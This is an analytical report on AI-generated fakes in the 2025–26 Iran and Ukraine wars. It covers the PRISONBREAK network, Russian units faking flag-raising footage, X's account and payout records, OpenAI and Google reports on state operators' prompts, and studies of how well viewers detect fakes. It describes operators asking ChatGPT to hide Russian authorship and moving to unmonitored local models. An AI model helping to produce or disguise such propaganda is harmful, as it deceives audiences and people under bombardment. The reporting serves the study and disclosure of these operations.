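Fittarelli and colleagues argue that the operators must have prepared the video in advance, which would mean they knew of the attack. This is the weakest point in the timing argument, because the clip appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and by mid-2025 a video generator could turn an old photograph of the gate into a few seconds of footage within minutes. The researchers concede that a professional group might have managed it without notice, but think this less likely. Other posts by the network support their view. Within an hour of the last strike, the same account posted an edited film that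 combined AI imagery with apparently real footage of guards abusing prisoners and called on people to storm the prison. The network had also shared at least nine posts of supposed unrest and burning military vehicles on 13 June, the day Israel's bombing began. One quick reaction could be luck or skill, but three in ten days make advance knowledge more plausible.

To decide who was behind the network, the researchers listed rival explanations and marked whether each piece of evidence was consistent with each one. They judged it highly likely that an Israeli agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was responsible. They rated the likelihood for the United States as medium to high and considered any other government unlikely. American officials apparently did not know in advance about Israel's strike on Hamas in Doha that September, which counts against a shared operation. Israel's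 foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, had also reposted the fake.

Sa'ar's repost deserves as little weight as the Iranian embassies' reposts of BRICS4CLICKS, since he may have believed the clip. A more serious gap is that all three explanations involve a government, when a well-funded exile group that wanted the regime to fall could also have kept office hours and registered accounts in bulk, and would only have needed to be quick. The researchers say they "cannot conclusively attribute" the network, partly because X does not share the account data that could settle the matter. "Most likely Israeli" seems a fair reading, but it is some way short of certain.

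The operators appear to have paid for attention rather than made money from it, so profit is a poor explanation. The researchers examined 83 of the accounts that had reposted a message from the pro-Israel account in the table. Seventy appeared to sell reposts, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts.

Paying for attention did not bring the operation a large audience. The appeal to free the prisoners had 46,000 views, and the most popular videos of people supposedly shouting "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies had about 60,000. A deepfake in which three well-known Iranian singers call for revolution had 466 views on YouTube. But views on X are a poor measure of what the operation achieved, because several international news organisations took the prison clip for real and republished it before the BBC's Persian service identified it as a fabrication. The operators clearly wanted this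 kind of coverage, since they tagged Persian-language broadcasters in their posts and forged a BBC Persian article and two BBC-branded videos.

The network also used the same low-effort methods as many other accounts. At least three of its protest videos were other people's recordings, some cropped, which its accounts presented as scenes from their own neighbourhoods.

### Russian flags over towns Russia does not hold

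Russian soldiers were faking captures of territory before they had AI. UNITED24 Media's *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War* describes how small groups would slip between Ukrainian positions and unfurl a flag in front of a drone's camera, then flee or, more often, die. The footage served as proof that Russia held the place. With AI, such footage can be made without sending soldiers.

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that maps the front line, identified 35 suspicious videos from 1 June to 30 August 2026. Commercial detection software flagged at least 10 of them as altered with high confidence. The rest are unconfirmed, but ISW believes the true number of fakes may be much higher. The software indicated the use of generators such as OpenAI's Sora and ByteDance's Seedance, according to Federalna's *Ruske snage koriste umjetnu inteligenciju za lažno prikazivanje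 uspjeha na frontu* (2026).

A typical fake adds a soldier and a flag to genuine drone footage. In July a pro-war blogger posted such a clip from Bilyi Kolodiaz, a settlement in the Kharkiv region. The Insider reports that volunteer analysts confirmed the location and then noticed that the soldier vanishes from the picture, followed by his flag. Ukrainian mappers said that Ukraine still held the settlement. A week later, Russia's Defence Ministry announced its capture, while Ukraine's general staff said the Russian troops were 10 kilometres away. These fakes undermine the analysts' basic method of finding where a video was filmed and concluding that the soldiers in it were there.

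These videos clearly serve Russia, and many come from military units or bloggers close to them, but it is less clear how high up the decision to make them was taken. ISW's view has shifted. In May, UNITED24 Media reported that ISW had described the flag videos as part of a broader Russian information campaign. By September, *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) called them a grassroots effort by bloggers and some units rather than a centralised practice. Daniel Mealie, who leads ISW's work on satellite images and maps, told the Financial Times the same in November, but added that the videos serve a campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Both can be true, since units can invent their own fakes and the Kremlin can welcome the result.

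When a battalion's officers fake a video, it is a state operation even if nobody in Moscow asked for it, because the battalion is part of a government body. The officers may be trying to satisfy their commanders more than to spread propaganda. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) relays the Financial Times' finding that units make the videos when commanders press them for results they have not achieved. A source familiar with the Kremlin told the newspaper that an officer boasts to the colonel of capturing a town, the colonel boasts to the general, and so on up to Putin. New orders are then based on the false claim, and soldiers die as a result.

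In October, Russian commanders told Putin that they had taken Dobropillia, a town in the Donetsk region, and he announced its capture. The Defence Ministry released drone footage of soldiers waving flags in the ruins. In one clip, the flag abruptly changes direction, as if its opposite edge had become attached to the pole. Ruslan Leviev, who heads the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, said neither compression nor a faulty camera sensor could cause this. Ukrainian troops still held positions in the town in November. The ministry also reposted several of the units' other fakes. It is unclear whether its officials were fooled or did not care.

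Even Russia's pro-war bloggers mock the use of AI to fake advances, which they call "neural flag-sticking", according to McHardy's *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories* (2026). In early December ISW relayed a report from the military analyst Rob Lee that the army had dismissed a regiment commander near Dobropillia for passing off AI-altered videos as advances. ISW could not tell whether this was an isolated case, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). If the report is true, it is good evidence that some of the fakes were meant for the officer's own superiors, because an army running a central programme of fakes would be unlikely to sack a commander for contributing to it.

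Official claims of Russian advances create demand for fake footage. Putin said that Russia captured 1,301 square kilometres in September 2026, more than seven times the 177 square kilometres that a pro-Russian mapping project counted. ISW calculated that Russia lost about 81 square kilometres overall that month, after including Ukrainian advances. When real gains are that small, commanders who want to show progress have little genuine footage to send.

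Exposure did not end the practice. A blogger's clip of 15 November credited Russia's 3rd Army Corps with an artillery strike in the town of Druzhkivka, but the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) judged that the clip had been altered with AI. Katola (2026), in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*, notes that ISW had already linked the same corps to earlier suspected fakes. In August, the channel Voin DV answered Ukrainian footage of recaptured villages with its own clips. ISW (2026) concluded that some of these were probably made or altered with AI, while others were old footage presented as new.

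None of these reports gives the number of people who watched the flag videos. The videos matter because they may have influenced what commanders, map-makers and negotiators believed.

### Weeping Ukrainian soldiers

A second type of fake about Ukraine has a much larger known audience, but the evidence of who made it is much weaker. In late 2025, AI videos spread showing Ukrainian soldiers crying, surrendering or begging not to go to the front. On one TikTok account that DW examined, most clips had a few thousand views, but the most popular had more than 2.1 million. Some still carried the watermark of Sora, an AI video generator. Several used the face of Aleksei Gubanov, a Russian critic of Putin who lives in New York and had nothing to do with them.

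Ukrainian officials blame Russia. Kyiv Post's *Russia Turns AI Videos Into Mass Disinformation Weapon, Ukraine Says* reports that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, citing the detection company Sensity AI, describes more than 1,000 synthetic videos as a structured system for targeting soldiers, civilians and Western audiences. The center belongs to a government at war with Russia, and identifying a video's likely audience does not show who made it. Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes* notes that NBC News analysed 21 such clips and attributed them to "unknown actors".

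The spread of the clips offers some support for the official view. Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025) reports that AFP found them in Greek, Romanian, Bulgarian, Czech, Polish and French, on the website of a Russian weekly and in a Serbian tabloid. Ian Garner, a specialist in Russian propaganda, said that they wear down Ukrainian morale because the soldier could be the viewer's brother or father. A hostile state would want that effect, but creators who aren't trying to affect Ukrainian morale also make clips of weeping soldiers, including the American versions on TikTok.

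Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, told the BBC that campaigns run outside the known state outlets give Russia "plausible deniability". RUSI's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026) quotes the remark. Deniability would make proof hard to find if Russia were responsible, but it does not replace that proof, because a well-hidden Russian operation and a trend unconnected to Russia would look alike from outside.

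### Fakes that officials borrow

Some official messaging needs no attribution because governments post it openly. The Reuters Institute described White House accounts that posted videos of the strikes on Iran under the government's own name. These videos count as a state operation, with or without AI, but viewers can see the source and allow for it. Iranian embassies' memes of Trump and the devil are equally open. An official account that shares a realistic fake as news is more troubling, because it gives the fake a government's authority.

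In several of the best-documented cases, the officials who spread a fake do not seem to have made it.

| Item | Maker, as far as investigators know | Official or state outlet that spread it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered satellite image of the US base in Bahrain | Unknown user of a Google AI tool | *Tehran Times* |
| "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" video | Arabic-language TikTok account | *Tehran Times* |
| BRICS4CLICKS posts | Unknown | Iranian embassies, a Russian diplomat |
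| First Lego-style video | Explosive Media | RT, Iranian state radio |
| Evin Prison gate | PRISONBREAK, most likely Israeli | Israel's foreign minister |
| Flags over Ukrainian towns | Russian units and bloggers | Russian Defence Ministry |

Of these cases, the satellite image has the least certain origin. Google's hidden watermark identifies the tool but not the person who used it, so the *Tehran Times* could have made the image or found it. The newspaper is responsible for publishing it either way. The Doomsday video was more clearly borrowed.

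Borrowing a fake that someone else made is free, takes a minute, and lets officials say they were misled if the fake is exposed. Governments can also choose material that audiences have already shown they like. But they cannot decide what gets made, which matters more to a government with a precise message, such as the call to free the prisoners at Evin, than to one that wants any picture of a burning city.

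### Ukraine and Iran compared

Russia and Iran both use fakes that did not start with senior officials. Russia's come from people inside the army or bloggers attached to it, and then reach the ministry. The *Tehran Times* took at least one of its fakes from an account with no known connection to the Iranian state. Clemson found that Iran's own covert accounts relied mostly on people writing posts.

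The flag videos also differ in subject from the fakes of the Iranian war. They show small scenes, such as one soldier in one village, because a commander has to account for a particular place. Analysts map the front in Ukraine daily and can check these videos against other footage. Fakes of the Iranian war tend to show large-scale destruction, such as a wrecked base or a city on fire, and they appeared when military censorship and delayed satellite pictures slowed checking.

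Commercial creators are active around both wars. DFRLab investigated 26 YouTube channels that publish in Russian as well as English, and eight of them stopped and resumed posting at the same times. But the Iran war suddenly gave such creators a worldwide audience on X and TikTok, where views can bring money. A Russian officer who fakes an advance is trying to satisfy a general and would have the same reason to do it without platform payments.

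## What platforms and AI companies report from their own records

Outside investigators must rely on what an account shows in public. Platforms and AI companies hold private records that could settle many of the open cases, and they have published a little of what those records contain.

### Payouts, logins and prompts

A platform can see the device and network used for each login and, if the user earns money there, the payment account that receives it. Someone who runs thirty accounts may give each a different name and message but will probably sign in to several from the same phone. Payout details are harder to disguise than locations, because the operator has to collect the money somewhere.

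AI companies can see an operator's prompts, which aren't visible to people reading the finished comments. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for comments in English and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the author was Russian.

Prompts can also show who gives the orders, which an account's behaviour almost never does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles for African news sites and sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions in Russian, with detailed feedback on earlier drafts. Such instructions distinguish a paid operation from a lone volunteer far better than posting times or hashtags.

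No company sees the whole process, because platforms don't see the prompts used to make a clip and AI companies rarely know how much it earned. Neither would see a ministry's bank transfer to a contractor, though an AI company might learn of it if someone mentioned it in a prompt.

### X's 99 percent

In the first week of the war, someone asked Bier whether anybody was paying for the AI propaganda. Bier replied, "In 99 per cent of cases, it's just people looking to game monetisation," according to NDTV's *X Exposes Pakistan Man Using 31 Accounts To Post AI Videos*.

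BBC Verify reported this as a share of accounts, but Bier said "cases", which could mean accounts, operators or investigations. Suppose X had looked into 100 operators, and 99 of them wanted money and ran one account each. If the other was a state operation with 47 accounts, the number the Revolutionary Guard's network had on X, the state would be 1 percent of the operators but have 32 percent of the accounts. A count of operators could also understate the commercial share of accounts, since commercial operators can have dozens of accounts too.

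Even if Bier meant accounts, the remaining 1 percent could have a large audience. The 23 accounts in BRICS4CLICKS, whose owner is unknown, averaged 34 million views each in a month. If X had examined 1,000 accounts and the ten that weren't after money averaged as many views, those ten would have drawn about 336 million views in a month.

X's records are also poorly suited to the question Bier was answering. X knows what it pays its users, but not what anyone else pays them. A user paid by both X and an Iranian contractor would look the same in X's payout records as a user paid only by X. The records could therefore support the claim that most of these accounts were trying to earn money from X, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody else was paying them.

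Bier published no data, sample size or method, and X did not answer BBC Verify's questions about the payment programme. The number may be a figure of speech. According to Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature*, Bier also promised roughly 99 percent accuracy for X's account locations. Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* reports that Bier has since stepped down and become an adviser.

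X has a reason to prefer this explanation. It can present spam as a problem solved by the change to its payment rules that it announced the same week. If governments were using paid badges to make propaganda look official, X would have been selling them those badges. But Bier's answer also amounted to admitting that X's own payments encouraged people to post fakes, and it fits what operators have told journalists and fact-checkers about their motives. Bier is probably right that most of the accounts were after money, but nobody outside X can check the 99 percent figure.

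### The "Iran War Monitor" accounts

Bier described only one case in any detail, that of a man in Pakistan who was managing 31 accounts that posted AI war videos. All 31 were hacked, and their usernames had changed on 27 February to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar.

X is much better placed than outsiders to find that one person controls a group of hacked accounts. Investigators often look for accounts created on the same day, but hacked accounts have different ages, followers and histories. The matching names would have suggested a connection, but only login or device records could show that the same person ran them all.

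The 27 February date is odd because the war began the next day, and a profit-seeker would be expected to react to the news. If Bier was using Californian time, 27 February lasted until 11:30 the next morning in Tehran, so the man could have renamed the accounts in the war's first hours. He could also have been betting that war was coming, as the crypto scammers who posted about it on 22 February seem to have been. Advance planning is a sign of a state operation, but the date is only weak evidence of one here.

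Bier said such people were trying to "scalp creator rev share", but did not say whether any of the 31 accounts were in the payment programme, what they had earned or where the money went. Pakistan was not on X's list of payout countries in August 2026, so the man may have hacked accounts whose owners already qualified and redirected their payouts abroad, or he may have planned to sell the accounts. X should be able to tell which from its records.

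In the same reply, Bier mentioned the "IDF Girl" accounts, a separate group that X had recently removed and that people had also run from Pakistan. He did not say that the man with the 31 accounts ran any of them. Together, the two cases show people in one country posing as both sides, which is weaker evidence of a profit motive than one person doing so. Bier said that the operators cared only about what gets impressions. That is plausible for the accounts posing as Israeli soldiers, since few Pakistanis would do so out of conviction.

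### Where X places its accounts

X made some of its records public in November 2025, when it launched a panel showing accounts' locations. Engadget's *X is changing its revenue-sharing policy* (2026) reports that dozens of popular pro-Trump accounts were in countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria. Fortune (2025) describes supposedly American accounts that NewsGuard traced to Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. These accounts had been among the main spreaders of a claim that Democrats bribed the moderators of a 2024 presidential debate. The panel also showed that some accounts supporting India's opposition Congress party were in Pakistan and Bangladesh, according to ThePrint's *Deluge of AI-generated Iran war videos from Pakistan* (2026).

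An account's location does not reveal its owner's motive. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) suggested both foreign influence campaigns and X's payments as possible explanations, and Fortune noted that no evidence linked the newly exposed accounts to foreign states. X seems to have thought the motive was money. In March 2026 Bier announced that X would give more weight to views from a creator's own region, to discourage people abroad from "gaming the attention" of American and Japanese users, but Musk paused the plan the same day.

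Travel, VPNs and X's outdated database all caused errors in the panel. Social Media Today reports that the panel also gave the wrong country of creation for some older accounts whose owners had connected through servers elsewhere. X hides the location of official government accounts, which Bier said was meant to prevent attacks on leaders. A rumour that someone in Israel was running the US Department of Homeland Security's account was false, because X had never shown a location for it.

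*Understanding X's "About this Account" Feature* (2025) explains that users can choose to show a region instead of a country, and that X adds a warning when it detects a likely VPN. The region option protects people in countries that punish free speech, but it also helps people who want to hide that they are posting from Tehran.

Even the promised 99 percent accuracy would leave many errors among the accounts that look suspicious to investigators. For example, 1,000 popular accounts that claim to be American might include 950 that are and 50 that are run from abroad. If X misplaces 1 percent of each group, it will place about 59 accounts abroad, and nine or ten of those, about one in six, will actually be American.

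### State users in AI companies' reports

OpenAI has been publishing reports on the users it bans for about two and a half years. Many of the cases involve governments or people working for them, but these users mostly made text. OpenAI rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts into other communities, platforms and the mainstream press.

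| Operation | Likely origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food, February 2026 | Russia | Posts and comments for the Rybar network | Top of 3 |
| No Bell, February 2026 | Russia | Articles and posts about Africa | Low 4 |
| Two campaigns on US technology policy, June 2026 | China | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Low 3 |
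| Dark Clark, October 2026 | Russia | Internal reports | 5 |

The ratings can't be compared with the view counts in other studies. No Bell was rated 4 because African news sites published its articles, although one of its Facebook pages had only about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. A fake missile video with millions of views could be rated lower if it stayed on one platform.

Dark Clark has the highest rating OpenAI has given any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and tried mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using ChatGPT to write the campaign's content. They used it mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian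 and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

Internal reports are good evidence that someone was directing the work, but they don't reliably show whether it succeeded. People who report to a superior have reason to exaggerate, as the Russian officers who faked flag videos did.

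The Iranian operation in the same disclosure, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, was more closely tied to the war with the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operation used seven invented Western journalists to place nearly 100 articles and posted more after the war began. These articles and posts were covert writing about the war rather than fake footage of it.

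OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes an earlier operation that resembles the Guard's network of invented Scots and Texans. Its operators wrote prompts in Persian to generate batches of short comments in English and Spanish about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics, which fake accounts on X then posted. Murray and Linvill, however, found no sign that a language model had written the posts in the network they studied. The two operations could be the work of separate teams with similar targets, or of one team that stopped using ChatGPT after OpenAI banned it.

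Video is a secondary product in OpenAI's cases. One Rybar user made clips with Sora to promote the Rybar brand. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that tried to use other companies' AI tools to generate videos for YouTube. OpenAI learned of this because the same people also used ChatGPT, and an operation that never used ChatGPT would not have come to its attention in that way.

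States can also use models that nobody monitors. The February report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. Weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and the use of Chinese models on local computers. OpenAI found matching memes online that its models did not appear to have made. OpenAI's reports therefore probably understate what careful state operators produce.

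Several of these operators were businesses. OpenAI judged that Stop News looked like the work of a marketing company. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the operators of one of the June campaigns were probably staff at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. A Rybar user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for clients and to help with proposals for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. A government's contractor may care only about the fee, so the same person can be both after money and working for a state.

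Google has found the same group of countries. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that people working for influence operations in China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia used Google's Gemini models to produce political satire and propaganda. Google had not found any of this content in circulation. The May edition repeats that finding in nearly the same words.

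By May, however, at least one war fake made with a Google tool, the satellite image of the American base in Bahrain, was circulating widely. If a known Iranian influence team had made it with Gemini, Google should have been able to link the image to that team, so the May statement is slight evidence that someone else made it. The evidence is only slight because Google does not say that it checked this image, it may have reused its wording from February, and the maker could have used a Google tool other than Gemini.

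Google also reports on operations it finds on the open internet rather than in Gemini's logs. The May edition describes one of these, Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that spliced real videos of journalists with montages and false audio, apparently using cloned voices. Private records do not remove all doubt about who is responsible. SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026) reports Google's view that the lines between Russian agencies, hacktivists and proxies are blurred.

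Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed No Bell, then banned the Facebook pages involved. One of them, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators acquired it from an unrelated supplier. TikTok, unusually, has publicly considered both profit-seeking creators and states as possible sources of the fake war videos of Iranian women soldiers.

### The effect of looking for states

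Investigators mostly find state operations when those are what they look for. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes part of the company's mission as disrupting attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to interfere in democracies. OpenAI (2025) explains that its investigators look for patterns in an account's behaviour over time. Government operations are often easier to recognise this way because earlier reports have described their habits.

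OpenAI's threat reports cover some commercial abuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a job scam from Cambodia and comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines, and the February 2026 report describes two scams as well as four covert influence operations. But scams have victims who lose money, and someone who generates a fake of a burning skyscraper to collect views is a less obvious case for a threat report. A company might refuse the prompt or close the account without publishing anything, so the absence of such people from these reports is weak evidence that they are rare.

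A hypothetical example shows how much a company's detection methods can skew its figures. Suppose 1,000 operators make war fakes, 900 for money and 100 for a state. A platform's payments team catches half of the commercial operators, who apply to it for payment, but only 5 percent of the state ones. It finds 450 and 5, so 99 percent of its cases are about money. An AI company's threat team, which looks for states, catches 60 percent of the state operators and 2 percent of the commercial ones. It finds 60 and 18, so 77 percent of its cases involve a state. Both companies describe their own cases accurately, but neither figure shows that 10 percent of all the operators work for a state.

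Some research is biased towards state sources by design. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would write posts supporting claims from state propaganda. The researchers collected about a million items a week from outlets and officials linked to Russia, China and Iran, and left out members of the public with no verifiable link to a state operation. That is sensible for testing models, but it means the collection cannot show what share of all falsehoods comes from states.

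### Disclosures that would allow a comparison

The most useful step would be for several companies to report on the same fakes, perhaps starting with the New York Times' set of more than 110. For each one, X, TikTok and Meta could say which account posted it first on their service, whether that account was earning money, and how many views each category of account received. Google and OpenAI could say whether their tools made it and, if so, what else the user was doing. Google could begin with the Bahrain image, and OpenAI with the clips of weeping Ukrainian soldiers that still carry Sora's watermark.

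The categories would have to include "unknown". If X treats every account without a visible link to a government as commercial, then the 99 percent includes accounts whose purpose it could not determine. Contractors would also need their own category, since otherwise a platform would count them as profit-seekers and an AI company would count them as states.

Companies could also avoid the selection effect by sampling. If X drew 400 war fakes at random, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, and investigated every account behind them, it could estimate the commercial share of views to within about five percentage points. This would take far less work than classifying every account, although any accounts X could not identify would remain unknown.

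For cases outside such a sample, companies could publish how each investigation began and how many commercial accounts they closed without describing them in a report. Readers could then tell whether a report full of Russian and Iranian cases reflected who was using the service or how the company searched. Companies might object that details would expose innocent users or teach operators how to avoid detection. That is a good reason not to publish logins and prompts, but a much weaker reason not to publish totals.

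## Studies of what fake war footage does to audiences

Even if every platform disclosed who posted each fake, the effect on viewers would remain unknown. A view on X means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. The person may have scrolled past it, laughed at it or believed it. Most viewers also live far from the war and have no decisions to make that depend on the post.

### Why views do not measure harm

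In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators and their misuse, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm from a synthetic picture depends on what someone does because of it. For example, a company loses money to a forged payment screenshot only if its accounts team accepts it without checking the bank records.

Fake war footage could do harm in four ways. It could leave people with a false belief, such as that Iran has sunk an American carrier. It could cause panic or bad decisions among people in the danger zone, who may flee from nothing or ignore a real warning. It could make people distrust genuine evidence. And it could put pressure on governments or markets to react to something that never happened. A rough way to compare two fakes is to count the people each one leads into a mistake:

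people misled into acting = views × share who believe it × share of believers who act on it

Suppose 20 million people worldwide see a fake video of Tel Aviv burning, and 50,000 people in Tehran see a false evacuation order. A third of each audience believes what it sees. Only one in 100,000 of those who believe the video has a decision that depends on it, such as whether to board a flight to Israel. Half of those who believe the order leave home. The video then misleads about 67 people into acting and the order about 8,300, although the video had 400 times as many views.

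The video also leaves nearly seven million people with a false idea of the war, which could matter if it changes how they vote or whom they support. Only studies of viewers can show whether it does.

### How well people recognise AI video

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to real war fakes in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They gave nine video generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other serious events, and the generators produced 16,056 invented continuations. Twenty reviewers then watched real and generated clips in random order and labelled each real, generated or uncertain.

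Three other studies used different kinds of footage. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used videos of one person speaking in public, made with seven recent generators. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) tested 87 viewers on historical, film and nature scenes.

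| Study | Footage | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Crises | 60.3% for AI clips, 71.9% for real ones |
| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking | 52.6% for AI clips, 76.0% for real ones |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes | 62.5% overall |
| *Synthetic Realities* | History, film, nature | 60% overall |

People do only a little better than chance, which is 50 percent in a test with two possible answers. Accuracy also varies widely between generators. Liang and colleagues' reviewers recognised only 40.7 percent of the clips from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as AI-generated and called 51.9 percent of them real. Across all nine generators, 633 clips each fooled all five reviewers who saw them.

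Ordinary viewers would probably miss more of these clips than the reviewers did. The reviewers knew they were looking for fakes, about nine in ten of the clips were AI-made, and each reviewer judged roughly 2,700 clips. Someone scrolling through news of an air raid has had no such practice and may never ask whether a clip is real. But a social media feed offers clues that are missing in a laboratory, such as the account name and sceptical replies.

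On average, participants in Xue and colleagues' study expected to get 62 percent right, almost exactly what they achieved, but they ranked themselves nearly 13 places too high among 100 Americans. Those who were overconfident in their individual judgments were more likely to call videos human-made and to say they would share them with family or friends. This is a correlation, and the clips showed things like cooking and cats, but it suggests that people who pass on fakes are disproportionately those who feel no need to check. People who rated their own AI literacy highly were also more overconfident.

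### Whether fakes change beliefs

People can mistake a fake for real footage without changing their views. A viewer who believes a fake video of Tel Aviv burning may already have thought that Iran was winning. To measure the video's effect, researchers would have to show it to a random half of a group and then compare the two halves' beliefs about the war and support for each side. No experiment of this kind with realistic fake war footage appears to have been published, so the best evidence comes from studies of written news.

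Givon-Benjio and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation and propaganda during wartime*, asked 792 Israelis to tell real headlines from fake ones during the war in Gaza. Participants did worse on headlines about the war than on other news. Right-wing participants did worse than others, as did people who dehumanised the enemy, believed in conspiracies, used social media more actively or were willing to use violence for their politics.

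Sceptical people also did worse. Someone who doubts everything rejects true headlines along with false ones, and so is no better at telling them apart. This matters for campaigns that tell the public to trust nothing. The study cannot show that the war itself made people worse at judging news, since the war headlines may just have been harder. It also measured whether people could tell true headlines from false ones, not whether the fakes changed their minds.

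The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from a real state-backed operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. On 20 September, they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a chosen slant. This became obvious when parts of the model's instructions appeared in the published text. One article included a note that its tone was critical of American support for the war in Ukraine.

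Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared those from before and after the change. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months before, and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers could not rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, had changed at the same time.

They then tested whether the articles' quality had declined. They randomly chose 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, and had 880 Americans read one or more from a single period. Each person rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above baseline. Those from the AI period were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and people found the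 site equally credible.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), an earlier experiment by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, concluded that AI-generated and human-made propaganda are comparably persuasive. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, the study surveyed 8,221 Americans and compared six articles from covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, with GPT-3's versions of them. Wack and colleagues regard their own result as support for its conclusion.

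AI therefore helped DCWeekly publish more propaganda without making it more persuasive. More articles persuade more people only if they also attract more readers, and the survey paid people to read articles that they might never have opened. The articles also made the site look like a working newspaper, so that its operators could plant invented stories there, and this may have been the articles' main purpose. One invented story claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

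These findings don't transfer easily to video. People may trust a film of an explosion more than an article about one, but a six-second clip contains no argument and may only confirm what the viewer already thinks. Researchers could easily test this, because any team can now make the clips.

### Panic, protests and prices

False messages are most dangerous to people under bombardment. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) describe how Israel told residents of Tehran to evacuate in June 2025, with notices that were vague or arrived in the middle of the night during a communications blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and forged official messages circulated alongside the real ones. Residents could therefore flee an invented strike or stay put before a real one.

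They do not say how many people made either mistake, and AI was only part of the problem. Many Iranians had stopped trusting their government long before, and some assumed it was inventing the death toll until they saw the damage themselves. But that distrust makes a forged alert more dangerous, because residents have no trusted authority to check it with.

A disputed claim affected governments most clearly in October 2023, after an explosion at a hospital in Gaza. Early reports blamed an Israeli airstrike, which Israel denied. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel-Hamas information war challenges media, public* reports that protests broke out in several Arab countries and that a planned summit between President Biden and Arab leaders was cancelled. The New York Times later admitted it should have taken more care with its first reports. None of this required AI. Because the explosion was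 real, the protests cannot be put down to misinformation alone, but the episode shows how little time governments may have to check a claim before they must respond to it.

The best-known case of a fake affecting markets is an image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which circulated as breaking news in May 2023. American share prices dipped briefly before officials denied the explosion. This kind of effect is much harder to isolate in the 2026 war, because real strikes were moving prices on the same days that the fakes circulated.

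### Real evidence dismissed as fake

After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Alimardani and Rigot report that some accounts run by opponents of the regime abroad immediately called it AI-generated, and that investigators then confirmed it was authentic. The Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own abuses as foreign fabrication, and these accounts were now dismissing evidence of an attack on Iranian children as fake.

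Individuals can face the same accusation. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky decided that he was an AI creation. They cited the garbled English embroidered on his blanket, which is common on cheap textiles, and he spent hours persuading strangers that he was real.

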